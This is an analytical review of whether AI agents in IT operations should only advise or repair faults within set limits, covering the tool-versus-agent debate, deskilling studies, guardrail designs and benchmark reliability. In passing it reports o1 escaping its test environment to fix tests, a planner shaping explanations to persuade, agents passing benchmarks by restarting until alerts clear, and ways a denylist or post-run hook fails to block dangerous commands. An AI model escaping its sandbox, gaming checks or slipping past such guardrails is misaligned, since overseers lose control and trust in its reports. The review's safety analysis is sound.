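In AI safety, the case for advice began as a proposal about systems far more capable than any at the time. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but leaves the driving to him.

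Karnofsky, quoted in Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), divided the work of tool and agent programs into two steps. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. Since programmers can usually separate the steps, he expected that they could run even an artificial general intelligence, a system able to reason across all subjects, in "tool mode". He thought this would be extremely useful and much safer.

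Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that such a tool would need four abilities that Karnofsky's outline left unexplained: working out what the user wants, predicting the results of actions, choosing a plan and explaining it. Even the explaining can be difficult. The full explanation for a chess computer's advice to move a pawn is a search through billions of positions. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. After a dozen answers like these, the programmers might require plans that people can understand, which would give the program an incentive to choose its explanations for their effect on the reader.

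Yudkowsky objected that "just make suggestions" describes a wish without specifying the program that would fulfill it. He did not claim that a system that acts would be safer, and he allowed that a planner might be the best design. He also admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what is gained when a person approves a machine's suggestion.

When an AI recommends a payment rollback, the engineer can check the advice by comparing two times on a chart and asking whether anyone has changed the data format. The engineer can also see within minutes whether the rollback worked. Yudkowsky's objection starts to apply when the AI proposes forty linked changes to network settings and the engineer can follow only the first few.

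### Why tools tend to become agents

Branwen argues that AI that only advises will lose to AI that acts, even if advising is safer, partly because the person accounts for more of the remaining delay as the AI improves. If a person accounts for a fraction $h$ of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times as fast. Suppose a payment incident takes ten minutes of machine diagnosis and twenty minutes for the engineer to wake up, read and act. An instant diagnosis would make the repair only one and a half times as fast.

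People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later the human players mainly picked among the program's suggestions, and by about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, were deciding more and more games. This argument fits chess unusually well because the person and the program can both see the whole position, whereas an engineer who knows about an unrecorded data conversion has information the program lacks.

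Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses which data to examine and which experiments to run learns more from the same effort. In operations, this mostly supports letting an AI choose its own queries. An AI with read-only access can do that, and so avoids the main weakness of RCACopilot's fixed handlers. But some experiments require a change. For example, rolling back three servers to see whether the delay falls tests the diagnosis and also begins the repair.

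Branwen grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the move to agents. The economic argument is a prediction about what companies will want, which can be bad for their customers. The prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that AI developers are trying to build agents because users want them. It adds that training for harder tasks tends to make models behave more like agents, whether or not anyone intends it.

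### Two cases against autonomy from 2025

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no lasting goals and would do nothing except report probabilities. One part would generate theories to explain the available observations, and the other would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. The Scientist AI could also check other AI agents by estimating the chance that an action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

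They want to avoid losing control of AI systems more capable than people. They argue that an AI poses this danger only if it combines intelligence, goals of its own, and a wide enough range of possible actions, so taking away any one of these should remove most of the risk. They accept that agents with narrow knowledge might be safe enough to run, especially if those agents can take only a few actions.

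An agent that can only restart payment servers has few actions available, but it probably has broad knowledge, because companies usually build such agents on general models. Most of the protection therefore has to come from enforcing the limit on its actions. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

Mitchell and colleagues argue more narrowly that nobody should develop systems in which the model writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set. They rank systems by how much the model controls what the program does, and argue that the risks to people grow with each level. At the level below, that of multi-step agents, people decide which functions exist, and the model decides which to use, when and how. They accept these semi-autonomous systems, depending on the task and on how people are involved.

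Bounded autonomy falls on the permitted side of that line if the agent chooses from a list of approved actions. The same agent with a general command line could fall on the other side, since it could write and run an unapproved program. Which side it falls on would depend largely on whether the surrounding system confined what the program could do, because Mitchell and colleagues' definition refers to breaking set limits, while their table of levels mentions only creating and running new code.

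The literature gives a company little reason to forbid an agent from restarting a server merely because it is an agent. The worries about deception, self-preservation and plans that nobody can check are about much more capable systems with much wider powers. Branwen's calculations about delay and the arguments about missing context, wrong diagnoses and skill already apply to routine operations.

### Whether advising keeps people skilled

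*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, is the standard account of how people lose skills when their work is automated. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. But skills decline without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be able to do its work well. A fault that the automation can't handle is also likely to be unusual and to need more skill than ordinary work. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may require the most spending on training.

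Evidence from medicine complicates the argument that this supports advice because the engineer keeps making the repairs. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen. The doctor still moves the camera, judges each mark and removes any growths, so this is advice in the sense used here.

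Four Polish centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations, when the doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

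The study was retrospective and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. The detection rate with AI was only 25.3 per cent, below the rate before AI was introduced, although randomised trials had found that such systems raise detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit because the doctors' unaided work had already got worse. A change in the patients would also explain the low figure. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

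*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

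| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while using AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was removed |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was removed |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. They suggest any decline may last only while doctors are using AI in their other examinations. That would fit the Polish result, since three months seems a short time for someone with decades of practice to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The doctors may have looked less carefully because they had grown used to the AI's help.

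The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points. The AI had no measurable effect on their detection while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, which it treats as an early signal.

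The Polish study is only a signal, and it bears more on advice than on autonomous action. The doctors still performed the procedure themselves, but their ability to spot abnormalities, the part of the work they shared with the AI, seems to have weakened. In operations the corresponding part is diagnosis, and Chen and colleagues designed RCACopilot so that engineers would not need to examine the intermediate evidence, although they can. An engineer who accepts its answer and types the rollback command gets practice at entering commands but not at diagnosis. Bainbridge had already seen little point in a computer giving instructions to an operator who merely carries them out, because a machine could do that part more efficiently. Bengio and colleagues make the related point that anyone can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and then doing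 it.

Advice can therefore preserve diagnostic skill only if engineers keep diagnosing problems themselves. Days without AI may not be enough, since the Polish decline appeared on such days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying "cognitive forcing", techniques that make people think a case through themselves. For instance, an engineer could write down a suspected cause before seeing the AI's. That would take minutes during an outage, while customers wait, so it makes more sense to practise on old incidents, using only the evidence available at the time and hiding the AI's recommendation. A company that lets agents make the repairs could run the same exercise.

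## The case for agents that act within set limits

Practice on old incidents may keep engineers able to diagnose faults, but it doesn't shorten the wait when a fault occurs at night. The main reason to let an agent make the repair is that the damage often grows during that wait. In the payment incident, every minute of retries adds traffic to an already struggling service. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) points out that network faults can spread within seconds, while people need minutes or hours to investigate and repair them.

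Some organisations also have too many faults for people to review each repair. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes a cloud network with more than 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. If engineers spent five minutes reviewing a proposed repair for each incident, the reviews would take 250 hours a day, or a full working day for about 31 people. When a repair is small and easy to reverse, reviewing it may cost the company more than the mistakes the review prevents.

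People also make mistakes when they carry out instructions. According to Zhao and colleagues, classic studies of internet services found that operators' actions were a prominent source of outages. An engineer who has diagnosed the payment fault correctly can still roll back the wrong service. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) add in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* that making correct changes to a network in the wrong order can leave it unsafe partway through.

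Malik says that autonomous repair eliminates the variation in quality that comes from fatigue, inexperience and time pressure. But agents introduce variation of their own, and Malik acknowledges that the randomness of language models conflicts with the predictability that safety-critical work requires.

### How the limits work

Bilal and colleagues describe an agent's authority as a contract. The contract lists the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must collect, the checks it must pass, how it must introduce, undo and record a change, and its budgets for time, cost and risk. They offer this as a template and have not tested it as a whole. Their survey found fairly strong evidence for systems that read and diagnose, and much less for systems that make changes.

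The first limit separates permission to read from permission to write. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents. An Observer plans the investigation but can't run commands, a Probe runs read-only commands, and an Executor makes changes. A fourth agent condenses their output for the Observer. An instruction planted in a log by an attacker could still reach the Observer in condensed form, so the Executor needs its own limits.

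AOI's Executor accepts only commands that match one of 47 approved patterns. A list of allowed commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it blocks anything its author didn't think of. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, part of the documentation for a commercial operations agent called Azure SRE Agent, gives an example of how a forbidden list can fail. A rule against the deletion command "rm -rf" doesn't catch "rm -r -f", which does the same thing. An allowed command can still do harm if the agent aims it at the wrong server, so the list of allowed commands should also restrict targets.

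Agents can also run checks before making a change. AOI's Executor can take one more reading first, which protects against acting on outdated information, which is what the AWS Enactor did. The system that Malik describes estimates how far the damage could spread by working out which customers a failed action would affect, whether spare equipment could carry the load, and whether other work in progress could make matters worse. If the possible damage exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the action and calls a person. These checks limit the size of a mistake, but a rollback of the wrong release could pass all of them.

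A demonstration of Azure SRE Agent in *Agent Hooks* (Vineela-Suri, 2026) shows how such a check can fail. The agent has to repair a database that has run out of connections. It may restart the database, and a script is supposed to block deletions and other dangerous commands. But the script runs after each command, and Microsoft warns in its documentation that a check at that point can't stop a deletion. The script also approves any command that contains the permitted restart, even if the same line also deletes a table. It allows everything that isn't on its list of dangerous commands, and the list omits changes to firewall rules, which Vineela-Suri says the script would block. If a check of this kind crashes, the action goes ahead unless the administrator has chosen otherwise.

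An action that passes should start on a small part of the system. The payment agent could roll back two servers out of forty and compare their response times with the rest. Some actions can't be divided this way. For example, restarting a company's only copy of a database affects everyone who uses it. *AgentSOC* (2026), a design for responding to cyberattacks, begins with a dry run that records what the response would do without carrying it out. Plans with a high projected impact go to analysts, and lower-risk ones can proceed automatically. A dry run can show which accounts the system would lock, but it probably won't show that one of them belongs to the person running tonight's payroll.

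After the change, the agent has to check that the service has recovered. Zhao and colleagues point out that a successful reply from the software doesn't show this. In Malik's system, a separate agent runs health checks, compares the equipment's state with the plan and keeps watching for a set period. That period has to be long enough for the problem to reappear. In the payment example, memory took about 50 minutes to fill up again after each restart, so a restart would pass any check that ended sooner.

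If the check fails, Malik's system restores the settings it saved beforehand. Rollback can't unsend an email or bring back customers who have left. STRATUS, a research agent designed to undo its failed repairs, can guarantee a clean return to the earlier state only under certain assumptions.

The agent also needs a stopping mechanism that doesn't depend on its own judgement. Malik limits how often the agents can act and how many devices they can affect at once. If too many repairs fail in one category of incident, the agents lose some authority for that category, and if failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to giving advice. Bilal and colleagues would also stop an agent when it has used up its budget, lacks required evidence or keeps getting contradictory readings. Stopping halfway through a rollback could leave some servers on the old release and others on the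 new one, so the company has to decide in advance what happens to unfinished work.

### What AOI and Nissist achieved

Yang and colleagues tested AOI on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that puts faults into running test applications and includes 13 repair tasks. The small model GPT-4o-mini completed one of these tasks with a basic agent, three with STRATUS and seven with AOI. Yang and colleagues think separating reading from writing explains much of the gain, because STRATUS sometimes attempted a repair before finishing the diagnosis and made the fault worse. AOI also manages memory differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separation.

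Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model from 2025, completed ten of the 13 with the basic agent. Limits on action evidently don't make up for a weak model. The scores count successful repairs, not the damage done by failed ones, which the limits are mainly meant to prevent.

In *Nissist*, An, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe a system of the same name that they built for Microsoft's cloud services. It works from troubleshooting guides, which a language model breaks into small units, each with a purpose, an action and links from possible results to the next step. When an engineer describes a problem, Nissist finds the relevant unit and fills in details such as the name of the service. If its execution engine has a function for the action, Nissist carries it out, reads the result and moves to the next unit. If not, it hands the action to the engineer.

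What Nissist does itself therefore depends on which functions it has. This boundary is convenient but only weakly related to risk. A team that adds a function for deleting old data also lets Nissist delete data, unless the team adds a separate approval rule. In the one case that An and colleagues describe in detail, Nissist runs a database query, which changes nothing.

Twenty on-call engineers, some of them new, tested Nissist on five incidents. Each engineer worked on all five, using Nissist for some and handling the others manually.

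| Incidents | Resolved without human intervention | Steps needing a person | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 77.19% | 11.28% | 98.93% |
| Hard | 52.63% | 15.79% | 94.85% |

At these rates, an hour's manual work on a hard incident would take about three minutes with Nissist. But it is unclear what was counted to produce the success rates. Twenty engineers and five incidents make 100 attempts, half of them with Nissist, and no whole number of successes in 50 or fewer attempts gives 77.19 per cent. An and colleagues also do not report how often Nissist took a harmful action. Zhao and colleagues, who count Nissist as one of only two audited systems with authority to make changes, note that the study did not analyse rollback or include a controlled comparison in production.

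### Review and Autonomous modes

Azure SRE Agent can either wait for approval or act on its own within set limits. Microsoft's *Run Modes* explains that in Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and then reports. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test systems, daily health checks and cost reports. A new agent starts in Review mode, but a new incident response plan defaults to Autonomous. A company that keeps this default for production incidents would therefore give the agent more authority than Microsoft recommends.

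In Azure SRE Agent, Review mode requires approval only for commands that act on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can still send emails or post messages without it. Administrators can add rules that allow a tool, deny it or require the agent to ask, but Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* states that the system approves "ask" requests automatically in Autonomous mode. Any user can also waive an "ask" rule for a single conversation. To set a firm limit on an autonomous agent, a company has to deny the tool, add a check that runs before it, or restrict the agent's permissions. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels. At the lower level, the agent can only read and must request temporary extra rights before it changes anything.

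Microsoft advises companies to start in Review mode, watch the recommendations for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous for alert types whose recommendations they always approve. This is sensible for restarts on a test system, but the sample can be very small. An alert that occurs twice a week would produce at most eight approvals in four weeks. Even if all eight repairs worked, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31 per cent (the 95 per cent upper bound). An unbroken run of approvals may also mean that the administrator has stopped reading the proposals.

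Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that the agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 of the company's internal services, and resolved "up to 50%" without human intervention. These figures show large-scale use but little about the value of letting the agent make changes, because the announcement doesn't report how many incidents needed a change or how often the agent made an incident worse.

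### Malik's incident-resolution system

Malik describes agents that repair a cloud network. An intake agent classifies each incident and decides whether the system is authorized to handle it. A planning agent chooses a likely cause and a repair, and sets the conditions for success and for giving up. An execution agent locks the device, records its state and makes the changes one by one. A verification agent then checks the outcome.

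The agents gain authority in stages. They begin by advising, then make repairs that people have approved, then act alone while people review the results later. At the next level, they handle approved categories of incident without human involvement. Promotion depends on their success rate, speed, unnecessary actions, rollbacks and human overrides. At the highest level, the agents can also revise their own procedures. Unless people review those revisions, the agents could follow procedures that nobody has approved, which is hard to reconcile with bounded autonomy.

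According to Malik's *From Reactive to Autonomous*, the whole change took about 18 months. The AI's recommendations were 94 per cent accurate while it only gave advice, but managers still required extensive demonstrations and a detailed safety analysis before they let it act. The agents later resolved 96.6 per cent of "qualified" incidents on their own, and the average time to repair fell from 10.2 hours to five minutes. Over six months, they went from handling 12 categories of incident to 47. Malik reports that they caused no incidents of the two most serious grades, and that on-call engineers got back 40 per cent of their time.

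These results support using agents for familiar faults, but they probably overstate the gain. Malik doesn't say how many of the 3,000 daily incidents were "qualified". The 10.2 hours is an average for common kinds of incident before the change, whereas the five minutes covers only incidents that agents resolved themselves, not those they passed to people. The organisation also standardised its rules and restructured its monitoring data at the same time, which could have made repairs faster even without agents.

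The safety record depends heavily on the limits. At Malik's rate of under 5 per cent unnecessary repairs, 1,000 repairs a day could still include dozens of unnecessary ones. These are harmless only if other equipment can carry the traffic while the agent works on a healthy device.

### Weighing a mistake against the wait

Suppose an agent can either act now or wait for a person. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent acts wrongly and $h$ the chance that the person does. Let $L$ be the loss from a wrong action that the company can't recover, even after a rollback, and $D$ the cost of waiting for the person. The expected loss is $pL$ if the agent acts and $hL + D$ if the person does. The agent should therefore act when $pL < hL + D$, or

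$$(p-h)L < D.$$

To take some invented numbers, suppose the agent acts wrongly 3 per cent of the time and the engineer 1 per cent. The outage costs $1,000 a minute and the engineer needs 20 minutes to wake up, read the evidence and act, so the wait costs $20,000. The threshold is

$$L^{*} = \frac{D}{p-h} = \frac{20{,}000}{0.03-0.01} = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

The agent should act if a mistake would cost less than $1 million. If a mistaken restart wastes $500, the agent's extra mistakes cost an average of $10, far less than the cost of waiting. If a mistaken rollback could destroy $5 million of converted data, the extra mistakes cost an average of $100,000, which is more than the cost of waiting, so the agent should wake the engineer.

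The agent can also take a safe action while it waits. If a restart keeps the payment service partly working and cuts the cost of waiting to $10,000, the threshold for the rollback falls to $500,000. This is a good reason to approve actions one by one instead of giving the agent a single level of authority for the whole incident.

The limits on the agent also change these values. Checks before an action reduce $p$. Trying a rollback on 5 per cent of the servers first could reduce $L$ as much as twentyfold, provided the damage stays on those servers and shows up before the agent continues. With an approval step, $h$ is the chance that a wrong action goes ahead after review. If the engineer approves whatever the agent proposes, $h$ equals $p$ and the approval step only adds delay.

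### What the calculation leaves out

The result depends heavily on $p$ and $h$, which companies rarely know well. If the 3 per cent came from nine wrong actions in 300 tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 1.4 to 5.6 per cent. With $h$ fixed at 1 per cent, the threshold could then be anywhere between about $430,000 and $5 million. An average can also hide large differences, since an agent may almost never fail on familiar faults but often fail on new ones. Bilal and colleagues propose blocking any action whose chance of breaking a safety rule exceeds a set limit, but they stress that the estimate of this chance has to come from independent tests on a stated range of incidents. Starting with frequent, simple incidents, as Malik advises, helps because they supply more cases for estimating $p$ and a mistake on them usually costs less.

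A single value for $L$ also hides rare disasters. Suppose 999 wrong actions in 1,000 cost $1,000 each and the other costs $500 million. The average is about $501,000, which is below the threshold, so under the rule the agent should act even though one mistake could bankrupt the company. If the agent is at least as accurate as the person, the rule has it act however large the loss. Malik complains that organisations fixate on the worst possible failure instead of the expected value, which is a fair criticism of a company that won't let an agent restart a spare server. But a company that couldn't survive the worst case has good reason to give it extra weight, and should probably not let the agent take actions that risk it.

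The rule applies to one action at a time, but copies of an agent can make the same mistake in many places. For example, agents might restart 200 servers with a 3 per cent chance of error on each. If the errors are independent, about six servers fail and the others take over their work. If all the errors have one cause, there is a 3 per cent chance that all 200 fail together and the service stops. The expected number of failures is six in both cases, but the expected loss is much higher in the second.

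AOI's results suggest that errors do cluster on certain tasks. In five runs with another small model, Qwen3-14B, AOI completed three of the 13 repair tasks each time, though not always the same three. Seven tasks failed in all five runs. If every task had the same chance of success and the runs were independent, only about three or four would have failed every time. Having the same agent try again, or a copy check its work, therefore protects less than it seems to. Limits on how many devices the agents can change at once protect better because they work even when every copy is wrong.

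Finally, a company might count only its own losses when it calculates $L$ and $D$. The payment company would count the sales it loses while the engineer wakes up, but it might not count the overdraft fees customers owe when a bad repair charges them twice. Both $L$ and $D$ should include harm to other people, since the wait also hurts customers who can't pay for a train home. Some harms have no sensible price. If a wrong action could cut a hospital off from its patients' records, the hospital should have a say in whether the agent may take it.

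## How reliably agents carry out operational tasks

The choice between acting and waiting depends on $p$, the chance that the agent acts wrongly, and published success rates are often a poor guide to $p$. A benchmark usually reports what share of many different tasks an agent completed, but the payment company wants to know how often the agent will succeed at one recurring task, rolling back a faulty release. Many benchmarks also give credit for naming the cause of a fault, which doesn't help customers until someone repairs the fault.

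### How errors build up

Suppose a repair takes $n$ steps, the agent gets each step right with probability $q$, and errors at different steps are independent. The whole repair then succeeds with probability $q^n$. For 20 steps at 99 per cent each,

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82,$$

so almost one repair in five goes wrong even though every step looks close to certain.

Checking helps a great deal. If the agent catches and repairs 90 per cent of its errors, the chance of an uncorrected error at any step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and

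$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.1)^{20} = 0.999^{20} \approx 0.98.$$

This assumes that the agent can still fix the error after noticing it, but an agent can't restore a deleted table that has no backup.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs. An agent that completes a task 90 per cent of the time has a $0.9^8$, or about 43 per cent, chance of completing it every time in eight independent runs.

Real errors are not independent, because later steps in a run build on earlier ones. If the agent wrongly decides at step 2 that a sale caused the high memory use, the next 18 steps may follow sensibly from that mistake. The formula then overstates the number of separate chances to go wrong. But the figure for checking becomes too optimistic, because an agent that has misread the evidence will probably misread it again when it reviews its own work. A check on something outside the agent's reasoning, such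 as customers' response times, doesn't have this weakness.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90 per cent of their runs on the same ten tasks. The first succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task, while the second always succeeds on nine tasks and never on the tenth. If each agent attempts every task eight times, the first will succeed all eight times on about 43 per cent of the tasks, and the second on 90 per cent. Most companies would prefer the second agent, provided they could find out which task it fails on and give that task to a person.

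### What repeated runs show

Yang and colleagues tested AOI on AIOpsLab, a benchmark of 86 tasks on three test applications. Of these, 32 require the agent to detect a problem, 28 to locate the faulty component, 13 to explain the root cause and 13 to make a repair. With the small model Qwen3-14B, AOI attempted every task five times. It solved 66.3 per cent of the tasks at least once, but only 38.6 per cent of its runs succeeded.

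Together, the two figures put an upper limit on the share of tasks that AOI solved every time. The 430 runs produced about 166 successes, spread over 57 tasks. After counting one success for each of those tasks, 109 are left, and a task needs four more to reach five out of five. AOI can therefore have solved at most 27 of the 86 tasks, or 31 per cent, in all five runs. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the agent solved 66 per cent of tasks at least once, although a company could rely on it for less than half as many.

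AOI tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly across the whole benchmark, as it did on the repair tasks. It failed 29 tasks in all five runs, but would have failed only seven or eight that consistently if it had had the same chance of success on every task. Yang and colleagues report that the versions of AOI that used GPT-4o-mini or extra training also failed these tasks. They attribute the failures to lasting gaps in the agent's knowledge, such as how to restore login settings on one kind of database, and think companies could use such gaps to decide in advance which incidents should go to people.

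Detection showed the opposite pattern. AOI solved all 32 detection tasks at least once, yet a third of its detection runs failed. Across the whole benchmark, a second attempt raised the share of tasks solved at least once by 19.8 percentage points, but the benchmark has an answer key that shows which attempt succeeded. A company dealing with a real incident has no such key, so if two diagnoses disagree, it still has to work out which one, if either, is right. Repeating a repair is riskier than repeating a diagnosis, because a failed first attempt may have changed the system.

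### Finding a cause and repairing it

Early benchmarks often tested only diagnosis, using recorded data. In the first tests on OpenRCA, published in 2025, the best agent found the cause in 11.34 per cent of cases. It used a model that is now several generations old. An agent working from recorded data also can't try something and see how the system responds, which is a large part of real investigation.

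*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests diagnosis and repair in the same run. It puts faults into live applications in 90 ways, including wrong settings, overloads, faulty disks and combinations of faults. The agent first submits an explanation of the failure. A language model marks the explanation against nine yes-or-no questions, and its verdicts agreed with a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases. The agent then works on the repair until it says it has finished, and software checks whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy.

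The researchers ran the agents three times on each problem in quiet conditions, and again with brief, harmless background disturbances, such as an unrelated program restarting. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents, while STRATUS was built for operations. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for quiet conditions first, then the result with disturbances.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
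|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. The relation between the columns may last longer than the scores. The agents completed the repair 68 to 89 per cent of the time after a correct diagnosis, and 22 to 62 per cent of the time after a wrong one. In quiet conditions, about 30 per cent of the successful repairs by STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 followed a wrong initial diagnosis.

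Clark and colleagues found two explanations for this. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy without understanding the cause. In other runs it noticed that the fault persisted, formed a new theory and tried again. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. A benchmark that scores only the final state does not penalise extra attempts. On a live payment service, each attempt is a change that affects customers, so a company should count the wrong changes an agent makes as well as whether it fixes the fault.

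Disturbances hurt diagnosis more consistently than repair. All the agents tended to focus on the first plausible anomaly they found, even when it was one of the harmless disturbances. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it as unrelated to the anomaly it was investigating. Real systems have many such disturbances, so a score from a test environment without them probably overstates how well an agent will diagnose faults in production.

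Other results confirm that agents share mistakes. One problem simulates a failing disk that occasionally returns errors. STRATUS and Claude Code each tried it three times, and in all six runs they blamed the application's code without checking the disk. A company that used one of these agents to check the other's diagnosis would have got the same wrong answer.

The agents also had trouble with failures that sustain themselves. In one such problem, a service gives up on requests after 50 milliseconds and resends them up to 30 times. A short burst of processor load makes requests time out, and the retries keep the service overloaded after the burst ends. The agents could usually spot the retry settings, but none identified both the settings and the capacity shortage that together caused the collapse. The payment incident also involved retries, from checkout, and a shortage of capacity.

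Clark and colleagues took 34 of the 90 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, another benchmark that uses live systems. In quiet conditions, the three stronger combinations in the table diagnosed and repaired 58 to 64 per cent of these 34 problems. They managed 15 to 28 per cent on 13 problems involving kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack. The figures for those 13 problems are imprecise because each rests on only 39 runs. Claude Code's result, for example, rose from 28 to 49 per cent when the researchers added disturbances, which presumably did not make the problems easier.

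Even the older scores may be too high. According to Clark and colleagues, an agent could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by restarting programs in a loop until the alert cleared, without fixing anything. In both older benchmarks, the tool that causes the fault runs where the agent can find it and switch it off. A company that tests an agent on its own systems can also overrate it if the test ends when the alert clears.

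### Repairs to databases

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on *DiagDBench*, a harder benchmark with 454 test cases on two widely used database systems, PostgreSQL and MySQL. Each case gives the agent a user's complaint, a set of queries that shows the problem, and a live database it can examine and change in up to 20 interactions. The agent then submits a report and a repair script. The benchmark recreates the fault and runs the script, so the script has to work on its own, without the agent's earlier trial and error.

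The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in a simple loop of reasoning, running a command and reading the result, scored 56.24 out of 100. The other models in the same loop scored between 42 and 45. These are not success rates. The repair counts for 70 per cent of the score and the report for 30. If $r$ is the time the queries take after the repair divided by the time they normally take, the repair earns

$$R = 80 - 10(r-1) \quad\text{for } 1 \le r < 8,$$

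provided the queries run without errors and still do what the user asked. It earns nothing if $r$ is 8 or more, and up to 100 if the queries run faster than normal. An agent that restored normal speed and wrote a perfect report would score 86. But an agent that left every query taking twice as long would lose only seven points from that, and a company with a promised response time might well count such a repair as a failure.

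Leftover slowness accounted for 56 per cent of the cases that Zhao, Kang and colleagues classed as errors for the best agent. The agents tended to deal with the main cause and stop without properly checking that the whole workload had recovered. This is partly encouraging, because software can measure response times and send the agent back to work. The scores may also understate performance on everyday faults, because the researchers selected cases that were difficult for a reference agent, and a database administrator could then suggest ways to make them harder.

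Two older systems that only write diagnostic reports scored about 20 with the same GPT-6 Astra model. A separate model call turned their reports into repair scripts, but it could not try a repair and then correct it. Zhao, Kang and colleagues take the gap as evidence for letting agents act and learn from the results. The gap is weak evidence on whether agents should replace people, because a competent administrator given the same report would also have checked the result and adjusted the repair. The two systems also worked from snapshots, so some of the gap may exist because they couldn't collect more data.

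### What written procedures add

An agent can also work from a company's existing runbooks. *Flow-of-Action* (2025), by Pei, Wang and colleagues, describes a system that finds the written procedure relevant to an incident, or drafts one if none exists, and uses it to guide the model at important points in the investigation. The system located faults with 64.01 per cent accuracy, compared with 35.50 per cent for an agent that simply alternated between reasoning and acting. Helper agents also filtered out irrelevant data and decided when to stop, so the procedures may not account for the whole gain.

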